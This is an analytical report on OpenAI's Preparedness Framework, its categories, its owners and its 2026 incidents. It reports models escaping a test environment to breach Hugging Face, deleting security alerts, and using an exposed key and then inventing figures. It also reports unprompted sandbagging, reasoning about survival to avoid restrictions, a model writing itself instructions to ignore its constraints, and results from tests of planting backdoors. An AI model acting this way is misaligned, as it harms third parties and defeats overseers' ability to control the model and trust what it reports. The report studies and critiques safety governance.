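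Persuasion is the only 2023 category that has no place in version 2. OpenAI had defined persuasion's risk levels by comparison with human persuaders. A model at the low level was as persuasive as a poor article, and one at medium matched an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with an ordinary person. A model at high was as effective as someone who could bring about change across a whole country, and one at critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

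The 2023 framework contained nine illustrative measures for persuasion. In one, testers would compare how far political articles by a model and by people changed readers' beliefs. In another, volunteers would have long conversations with a digital "friend" that was either a model or a real person. Others would measure donations to charity or whether people installed a browser extension. OpenAI also used persuasion for one of its two worked examples of the procedure. In it, the Preparedness team reports that a newly trained model poses high risk, the SAG accepts the evidence, and the company withholds the model until safeguards bring the risk back to medium.

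In April 2025, OpenAI assigned persuasion to three other instruments. The first is the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, which prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The second is a set of limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. The third is its investigations of misuse, including influence operations, in which a government or group secretly tries to sway the public. OpenAI also mentioned ongoing studies of how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being, and it was supporting state legislation on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

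These measures can be useful, but unlike the old tests, they don't measure how well a model can persuade people. Suppose a new model is unusually good at talking people out of voting. Under the first framework, testers could discover this before release by measuring its effect on volunteers, and a high enough result would have delayed the launch. Under the new arrangement, the model is supposed to follow a rule against political manipulation. If someone gets around the rule, investigators may find the account and ban it, but only after the campaign has begun.

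Misuse monitoring was already one of the nine measures in 2023, when OpenAI proposed counting how many people used its models for political persuasion. OpenAI therefore kept this part of the old category and dropped the requirement to do the rest. In February 2025, it had assigned the monitoring of products in use to its platform safety teams, so they are the most likely owners of this work. OpenAI didn't name a team when it moved persuasion two months later.

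The investigations have continued. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a report from 8 October 2026 on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI. OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec later that month. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version centres on five values, including human agency, and directs models to help users make their own decisions. That is compatible with a ban on political manipulation, but CNA's summary doesn't mention whether the specific rule remains.

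Some of the old persuasion tests had little to do with politics. In 2023, OpenAI's persuasion category included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Testers were to check whether a model could get OpenAI employees to reveal their passwords, run code with a hidden flaw or copy the model's weights to a new location. Parts of this reappear in version 2 under other names. The Research Category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where an attack requires it, and the one for undermining safeguards includes deception. OpenAI didn't present these as successors to the persuasion tests, so the connection is an inference. On that reading, OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework but kept the tricking of people as part of an attack as a subject for research.

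### Did the persuasion tests disappear from system cards?

The framework shows when OpenAI's duty to publish persuasion results ended, but not when the tests ended. When OpenAI announced version 2, it listed six earlier releases for which it had published preparedness findings. The last was GPT-4.5, which came out while persuasion was still a tracked category. Version 2 gives o3 as an example of a model covered by the new procedure, under which OpenAI promised to publish evaluations "for each Tracked Category". Since persuasion was no longer one of these, a persuasion score in a system card would be voluntary from o3 onwards.

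Comparing the GPT-4.5 system card with later ones can show when OpenAI stopped publishing persuasion scores, but not whether anyone still runs the tests. OpenAI may have ended the work or kept the results private, or another team may now do something similar for the Model Spec. This uncertainty matters as much for ownership as the answer would, because an outsider could ask the Preparedness team for the persuasion score under the first framework, but the second doesn't require any team to have one.

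### Was OpenAI right to remove it?

One argument against removing persuasion is that OpenAI reversed its conclusion about it while hardly changing its standard of severity. In 2023, OpenAI believed that a model rated high for persuasion could dramatically affect elections, and that one rated critical would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It then defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. The 2025 definition keeps the same sum and replaces "many" people with thousands.

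Deaths and dollars are also poor measures of this kind of harm. Stealing an election might kill no one and have no obvious price, yet it could still be among the worst uses of an AI model. A framework that covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage will tend to miss it.

OpenAI had already responded to some of these objections. It argued that persuasion risks do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions, such as reliable ways to establish where a video came from. This argument has some merit, because whether an influence campaign succeeds depends on the audience, the media and the number of accounts behind it, none of which a developer controls. A laboratory score for persuasiveness might also be a poor predictor of a model's effect on any particular election.

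OpenAI's argument justifies taking persuasion off the main list, but it doesn't explain why persuasion didn't qualify as a Research Category. OpenAI created that group for abilities that need better threat models before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that are dangerous mainly because they undermine other protections. Persuasion seems to fit both descriptions. If OpenAI had made it a Research Category, it would not have had to test for persuasion at launch, but it would have committed to developing a threat model and improving measurement.

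Later events somewhat weaken OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion. Google DeepMind later added harmful manipulation to its own framework as a risk domain, and OpenAI listed the same danger in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. That listing does not contradict the earlier decision, because the Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold for severe harm. But OpenAI set no capability levels for manipulation and named no owner for its tests, so the testing work stayed roughly where the 2025 revision had put it.

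### Astra and the rule to halt development

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before any model got there, but Astra reached Critical before that update.

The 2023 framework included a scenario for this kind of event, in which the Preparedness team forecasts that a model still in training will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for an urgent review, the SAG and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are ready. In practice, OpenAI had much less warning. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that OpenAI concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days.

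OpenAI immediately tightened its controls. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* lists measures including isolated test environments, stronger encryption of Astra's weights, and monitoring of its reasoning that can interrupt risky activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new standards, but a significant number of other workloads were still waiting. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was on hold.

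The partial pause was a serious interruption, but it was consistent with version 2. That version requires a full halt when a model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards. In August, OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out that level. For a model that is forecast to reach Critical, version 2 requires additional safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI formally concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find and exploit new flaws in many well-defended systems by itself. The same announcement has a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities. OpenAI can therefore argue that it had specified the safeguards by the time it made the finding, and that the duty to halt never took effect.

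On a literal reading that is probably right. Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to put the Critical standard in the framework, and doesn't name anyone who must approve it. But on that reading the rule is much weaker than it seems. A model that met the threshold on 1 September may well have met it on 7 August, while some of its training was allowed to continue. If OpenAI can delay the finding until its safeguards are ready, the halt will never begin. This gives the people who run and interpret the tests a great deal of influence, because the date they reach a firm conclusion determines which rules apply.

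The looser 2025 wording, which replaced "all software projects" with "many" critical systems, may also have mattered. Astra might not have met the older version, but it could still have qualified through the second route to Critical, which covers new attack strategies and did not change.

Two days after the finding, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Axios reported that OpenAI warned users the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when the task has nothing to do with cybersecurity. For customers who use the model through their own software, a flagged task stops.

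### The rewrite and the missing successor

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new precautions to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to the separate breach of Hugging Face in July. Astra had no part in the breach, which involved a different unreleased model.

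The breach showed the risk of deciding how closely to monitor a model from estimates of its abilities. OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped, so it was not running its new monitoring on it, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's report. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations on models at least as capable as its Sol model. This uses additional computing power equal to about 20% of the amount being monitored.

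The new procedure also makes three teams responsible for stopping work. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security doesn't report which team decides if they disagree. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says researchers whose projects fall short of the new standards cannot proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet them.

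OpenAI had probably not published the rewritten framework by mid-November 2026. The main evidence is the company's safety news page, which lists a new Model Spec, several system cards and a tool for stopping AI workloads between 7 October and 9 November, but no new framework. That list would not include a framework released in September or published elsewhere.

There is therefore no new list of categories to compare with the old one, and no new assignment of owners. The changes OpenAI described in August all concern safeguards, and none adds or moves a category. They include monitoring throughout development, earlier work on alignment and security, and more computing power for understanding how models reason, according to Free Press Journal.

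The breach suggests that the main list might need to include long-range autonomy. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked another company without anyone directing them to, which comes close to version 2's definition of that ability. OpenAI had moved it from the main list to research sixteen months before announcing the rewrite, and hasn't said whether it will move it back.

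## Who tests for risks that are only under research or fall between categories?

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has five Research Categories. Long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, and nuclear and radiological threats came off the main list in 2025. The other two, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, had no category of their own before. A model sandbags when it behaves differently in a safety test than in real use, so that the result is misleading. It undermines safeguards when, for example, it deceives overseers, colludes with the models that monitor it or plants weaknesses in safety code.

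### What OpenAI promises for the five categories

For all five, OpenAI promised to develop the threat models, work towards rigorous tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also promised to review the latest research on each category periodically and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can recommend changes to the framework or to the company's practices. It didn't say how often it would do these reviews, which team would do them, or whether its own staff or outside partners would build the tests. Most importantly, the framework doesn't require a test before launch for any Research Category.

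OpenAI did write down what it might do if a model turned out to have one of these abilities.

| Research Category | What the model could do | Listed response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out enough steps, undirected, to cause a harm described at High | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Make safety tests invalid by performing differently in them | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
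| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, causing severe harm | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Work against the protections placed on it | Require the case for the safeguards to hold up anyway, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or obtain a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

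Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are partly about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked. People who test for bioweapons knowledge push a model as hard as they can to find the limit of its ability. To test propensity, they would instead have to observe the model in a realistic situation, without prompting the behaviour and without the model detecting that it is being watched. Alignment researchers are the more obvious people to build such a test, but OpenAI didn't assign it to them or to anyone else in its framework.

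### Safeguards that depend on an optional finding

Some of the protections in the Tracked Categories depend on these findings. If a new model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse, but the biology entry contains nothing about misalignment. The duty to report on misalignment safeguards comes from the long-range autonomy entry in the table above and applies once somebody has found that the model is autonomous. If nobody tests for autonomy, OpenAI can launch the model without the report and still comply with its framework.

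Sandbagging affects even more of the system. A low score in any Tracked Category is reassuring only if the model did not deliberately underperform, yet a low score allows the SAG to end its scrutiny. OpenAI must run the Tracked Category tests at every launch, but it is not required to run the sandbagging test needed to trust their results.

This arrangement is defensible. OpenAI could hardly promise a rigorous test that didn't exist, and a bad test of autonomy might be worse than none because people would trust it. But the company could instead have assumed that a model has the ability until somebody shows otherwise. It already does something like this in biology and cybersecurity, where it has treated models as High because it could not rule High out.

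### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The consequences became public in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the preset levels on all three of OpenAI's tests, which used professional hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached High but treated it that way as a precaution.

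A High rating in cybersecurity requires misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The claim mattered legally because California's Senate Bill 53 had taken effect the month before, and a developer that broke its own published framework could be fined millions of dollars. The state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

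OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said that the safeguards are required only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI had already acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

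Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

### The evidence on autonomy

OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked autonomy was weak. The company wrote that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and "had to lean on proxy evaluations" such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on the command line. OpenAI's spokesperson said that internal experts, including the SAG, confirmed the conclusion. OpenAI also reviewed staff use of its coding models after the fact and took the results as evidence that this model was rarely inclined to misbehave. But those results concern the model's propensities, and a model that is not inclined to misbehave may still be able to act alone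 for days.

The watchdog's evidence was also indirect. It pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes autonomy in the newer model plausible, but topping a benchmark is not the same as carrying out a severe cyberattack without direction, which OpenAI's definition requires.

The best evidence on either side was in the cybersecurity chapter of OpenAI's system card. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks (80%), compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

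Other results supported OpenAI. A simulated attack counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, which is a generous standard for a model that is supposed to work unsupervised. The security company Irregular tested the model on separate multi-stage attacks that required it to plan, choose between branches and recover from errors, and the model solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints against instructions, and the testers had to restart it.

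Together, these results make it unlikely that GPT-5.3-Codex could have run a severe attack alone from start to finish, but they don't rule it out. Most came from people testing something else.

### Which reading the text supports

OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, where it introduces the scenario of an autonomous model getting around the company's own monitoring. In the next column, which lists the safeguards, one line requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment but doesn't mention autonomy.

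OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so one can argue that each safeguard applies only where its risk does, and that the internal risk arises only with autonomy. The response listed for long-range autonomy also fits this reading, since it makes autonomy the trigger for a misalignment report.

However, the appendix on misaligned models is hard to reconcile with it. OpenAI lists five claims that could show its misalignment safeguards to be sufficient, and the first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could never use this claim for a model at High in cybersecurity if the requirement applied only after somebody had established that the model was autonomous.

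The text therefore supports the Midas Project's claim that the duty applied, if OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI didn't dispute this, and it described its monitoring of internal coding use as large-scale. But the duty didn't necessarily require new safeguards, because OpenAI could have met it by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act alone.

For that, the appendix calls for long-range autonomy evaluations, but OpenAI had just written that it had no robust ones. It could still point out that the appendix is illustrative and try to rely on the proxies and its experts' judgement. It could not rely on the monitoring, because it had conceded that reviewing activity afterwards was not adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks.

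OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed High capability in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but when it could not measure autonomy properly, it assumed that the ability was absent. The assumption about autonomy removed a safeguard that the High cybersecurity rating would otherwise have required. A team with a duty to test for autonomy might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had to set a threshold in advance and defend it.

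### What Apollo Research found

Of the five Research Categories, only sandbagging has its own section in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, and the results came from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception in AI models. Apollo tested a nearly finished version of the model for sandbagging and also for sabotage, which relates more to undermining safeguards than to sandbagging.

In the sabotage tests, Apollo gave the model short machine-learning tasks in an isolated environment and told it to compromise another AI model by training it further, such as by inserting a hidden backdoor, making it sandbag or teaching it to pass secret messages. Apollo scored ten attempts and used the best. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also did better than human machine-learning practitioners.

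OpenAI described the study's limits. Apollo had instructed the model to commit sabotage, so a high score doesn't mean that it would do so unprompted. The tasks were short, and nobody monitored the model as a company would monitor real research, so the tests couldn't establish whether the model could hide its sabotage.

Apollo also looked for unprompted bad behaviour. The model concealed important information from users or developers about as rarely as earlier models did. But it sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions gave it no reason to. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

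Apollo warned that the gains in sabotage might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's position on autonomy was such an argument. Apollo's result doesn't refute that position, because skill at short acts of sabotage is not the same as autonomy, but it is a reason to be less confident in the position when the evidence for it comes from proxy tests.

The sandbagging result should have affected the other tests as well. In biology it probably made little difference to the High rating, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI ruled out High because the model scored low on two tests, one of which asked it to diagnose 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The framework's listed response to sandbagging is to find a better way of testing or to use a cautious upper bound,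 but the system card describes neither for these tests. OpenAI does count refusals as successes when it judges thresholds, but a sandbagging model can simply give a wrong answer. Apollo hadn't reported sandbagging on research engineering, so the scores may well have reflected the model's real ability. Still, nobody had the stated job of applying a finding from one category to the tests in another.

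### Who was responsible for preventing the Hugging Face breach?

Five months later, a cybersecurity test led to misaligned behaviour on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model when the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. For the evaluation, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks, according to the company's first statement, quoted by Common Dreams.

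The people running the test were closest to the problem. But under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, their job was to measure the models' capabilities, using versions of the models that almost never refuse. This is sensible for measurement, but it also removes one of the main protections against a dangerous model, and OpenAI wrote no matching rule about how to keep the test itself safe.

Cybersecurity testers had already seen milder behaviour of this kind. In one of the simulated attacks used to test GPT-5.3-Codex, the model set off so many alerts that the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, got into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft", fixed the flaw in the test and reported the episode as evidence of cyber ability. That was reasonable because the model was supposed to evade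 defences, but a team that tests whether models undermine safeguards would probably have treated the same log as a warning about test environments.

The behaviour in July fits several Research Categories. The models got past their containment, which is close to undermining safeguards. They acted without direction for days, which suggests long-range autonomy. Cheating on a test also fits the literal definition of sandbagging, because it makes the result differ from real performance, but the listed remedies are meant for models that score too low. The framework did not require anyone studying these areas to test either model before the cybersecurity evaluation began.

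The security staff had the clearest duty. Version 2 requires strong security controls for models at High while they are in development, including isolating workloads and dividing up networks, which should keep a model inside a test. But OpenAI wrote these controls mainly to stop human attackers and disloyal insiders, so it's debatable whether the security staff were supposed to defend against the model.

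Going by the text, security was responsible for containment, but no category's owner was responsible for preventing the misbehaviour. Responsibility for the system as a whole lay with the SAG and the head of the safety organisation, who jointly oversee how the framework is designed and carried out. OpenAI's first response was also at a senior level. It began a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

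The breach also reopened the February dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. If its models could operate independently for days, the condition that OpenAI had read into the framework seemed to be met, at least for whichever model was doing the work. The breach in effect provided a finding on autonomy, which no one had been required to produce.

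Several experts went further and argued that the models had reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. Johnston agreed that a plain reading of the threshold supports this, but thought it could be disputed because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the breach might not qualify. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about Critical but promised a technical report.

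### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's changes in August mostly applied regardless of risk category. Besides adding the new monitoring and the three teams that respond to its alerts, the company tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, as described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A cybersecurity test and a routine training run can go wrong in the same way, so it makes sense to base the precautions on the activity rather than the subject of the test.

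By November, OpenAI was also listing alignment tests among its precautions for internal deployment. If it runs them on every model, the argument over "in conjunction with" will matter much less in practice, because OpenAI will no longer need to find autonomy before it looks for misalignment. But the requirement in version 2 is still as ambiguous as it was in February, and the promised clarification has apparently not arrived.

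### The procedure for disclosing misalignment

Another incident exposed a gap in reporting. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known about it. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident fitted neither description cleanly.

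On 16 September, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for such cases. Any employee can flag an incident and ask for it to be made public. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They put each case on one of three tracks, which are set out in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*:

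- Cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, with a target of 12 business days.
- Large investigations, for complex cases that may involve notifying third parties. These have no deadline.

OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious incidents therefore have no reporting timetable. Some flexibility is reasonable when another company has been attacked and the flaw may still be open, but OpenAI could have set a deadline for a first notice and allowed more time for the full report.

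Press accounts differ slightly on who makes the decisions. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, while according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, technical staff decide whether to publish. In both accounts, misalignment now has identifiable owners once somebody has noticed it, whereas version 2 doesn't provide such owners for any of the Research Categories.

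OpenAI published six cases with the procedure. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its work so that it could continue later, and included instructions in them to ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

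The second case shows why a reporting procedure can catch behavior that a list of categories misses. Using somebody else's key is a small cyber intrusion and inventing figures is dishonest, but both fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm, and none of its categories would have required anyone to look for them. An employee can report such behavior without first deciding which category it belongs to.

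The procedure doesn't replace testing, however, because it begins only after a model has misbehaved and somebody has noticed. OpenAI warned that the six reports are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, so they cannot be used to tell whether a new model is better or worse than the last. One of the cases dated from October 2025, eleven months before the public heard of it. The new deadlines should shorten such delays for simple cases.

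OpenAI will give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria work well for informing researchers but less well for holding a company to account, because a failure that keeps recurring in the same way would rank low. The wiki episode might still have gone unreported under them, since OpenAI's excuse was that it had seen similar behaviour before. As Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), the process "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is preparing proposals for reporting such incidents to the US government.

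## Who has led OpenAI's testing for these categories since 2023?

OpenAI has had three heads of Preparedness since it set up the team in October 2023. About ten months passed between the second and the third, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have named a fourth since the third moved to other work in the summer of 2026. The post matters because Preparedness is the only team that OpenAI has assigned, in a published framework, to test every category on its list.

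| Period | Head of Preparedness | What happened to the categories |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI published its first framework, with four categories |
| July 2024 to early 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | The four categories stayed in force |
| Spring 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody publicly named | OpenAI published version 2 and treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology |
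| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity |
| Since August 2026 | Nobody publicly named | OpenAI designated Astra Critical and began rewriting the framework |

### From Madry to a vacancy

Madry joined OpenAI in 2023 and ran the team from the start. He came from MIT, where he had directed a centre for machine learning and is still a professor on leave, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Besides testing for the first framework's four categories, the team helped develop the company's rules for testing and monitoring, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). Madry's job was presumably to hire and direct specialists in each category, since nobody is an expert in all four.

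In July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning. Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness together with Weng, who ran the wider safety systems group. Chief executive Sam Altman described the change as part of unifying the company's safety work. Weng left later that year. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke succeeded her as head of safety systems and that his work included the preparedness evaluations. The tests therefore had two managers, and outsiders couldn't tell how Heidecke and Quiñonero Candela divided the work.

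Quiñonero Candela gave up the post shortly before OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025. That month, a company spokesperson said Sandhini Agarwal had led the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which judges the test results, for two months. The spokesperson said she ran all of the governance work, including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. Nobody was publicly known to be in charge of the testing itself then.

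At about the same time, a former employee complained anonymously that safety work was very siloed, and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. One complaint is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people inside OpenAI didn't know who owned the testing either.

OpenAI replaced its list of categories near the start of the vacancy and treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology three months later. Somebody must have built and run the biology tests for that model without a head in place, but the public didn't know who led them, even though they were behind one of OpenAI's most important safety findings.

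### One post for every category

On 27 December 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a new Head of Preparedness. According to the job advertisement, the new head would be responsible for building and coordinating capability evaluations, threat models and safeguards. They would also guide the interpretation of test results and make sure the results informed launch decisions. OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biology as examples of the risk areas.

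This assigns the first two duties of ownership more clearly than anything in version 2. One person would be in charge of both the threat models and the tests. The SAG and the chief executive would keep the other two duties, but anyone who guides the interpretation of the scores has a lot of influence over those duties.

Eight months after publishing its three Tracked Categories, OpenAI still advertised for one person to be responsible for testing all of them. Specialists for each category may have worked under that person.

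Scandinaro left Anthropic to take the job in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same month, so he can hardly have had time to shape its tests. He held the post for about five months, by The Next Web's count, which is less time than OpenAI had left it empty.

### Which categories had specialists

For most of the period since 2023, public evidence doesn't show which people led testing for each category. The December 2025 job advertisement mentions biology and cybersecurity only as parts of a larger role.

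The *Financial Times* provided better evidence in August 2026, when it reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team. In Infobae's account of that report, the team's work went to several parts of the company, including specialist teams for cybersecurity and biosecurity. If these teams already existed, OpenAI had experts in both fields outside Preparedness before the end of July. It isn't clear what they had been doing, but a biosecurity team might have been building filters to block dangerous questions while Preparedness measured how much the model knew about pathogens. In that case, the reorganisation would have made the same people responsible for both the tests and the safeguards.

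OpenAI's reply to the report is the first sign of a separate leader for AI self-improvement. OpenAI hasn't named Scandinaro as that leader, though he is an obvious candidate because he now works on the implications of AI systems that can improve themselves without human intervention. Studying those implications is a different job from testing whether a model can do the work of a research engineer.

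None of these accounts connects anyone with any of the five Research Categories.

David Robinson's work cut across the categories. He led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, and he oversaw them for 12 launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Reporting is one part of an evaluation owner's job, but OpenAI evidently had a separate leader for it. The person credited with leading a system card may therefore not have built any of the tests in it.

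### The merger of safety and research

The reorganisation began before the dispute over Preparedness. On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia (Amelia) Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

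Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Within about a month, OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems and the person who had led the SAG in 2025, and Scandinaro had stopped running Preparedness. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation.

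OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety" by mid-August. It may have made her appointment permanent, or a spokesperson may have left out the word "interim". The head of the safety organisation oversees the framework jointly with the SAG, so if Jain fills that role, she helps to oversee the rules and also manages the people who lead the testing.

Her manager oversees both research and safety. That could help the testers, since an executive who controls both can stop a training run without persuading a rival department. It could also weaken them, because the same executive has to answer for the delay. The July memo doesn't show which effect is stronger, and a company under commercial pressure could easily experience both.

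### The dispute of August 2026

The *Financial Times* reported that the Preparedness team ended in late July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas including biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and pointed to its research leaders for the three Tracked Categories, who all report to Jain.

Some outlets corrected their coverage. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and added, without giving a source, that it "understands" that Scandinaro's departure from the post was the only change to the team. The Next Web published the denial above its original article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

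The many articles about the dispute draw on very few independent sources. They rely on the *Financial Times* for the claim that the team was gone, and The Next Web, Engadget and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) all quote the same statement from OpenAI. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* repeats the original claim without the denial. It also describes the mission alignment team as a predecessor of Preparedness, although OpenAI created the mission alignment team almost a year after Preparedness.

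In both accounts, separate senior people lead the work on biology and cybersecurity, and that work continues. Neither side disputes that Scandinaro has moved. OpenAI added that AI self-improvement also has a leader and that the leaders report to Jain.

The *Financial Times* and OpenAI dispute whether Preparedness still exists as a team. The *Financial Times* placed the new leaders in other teams, while OpenAI said only who their manager was. OpenAI didn't say that the leaders work outside Preparedness, so The Next Web goes a little too far in treating the arrangement as undisputed. The leaders might all belong to Preparedness, in which case the team has lost only its head. Or OpenAI might have kept the name for a loose group of people who do their daily work in other teams.

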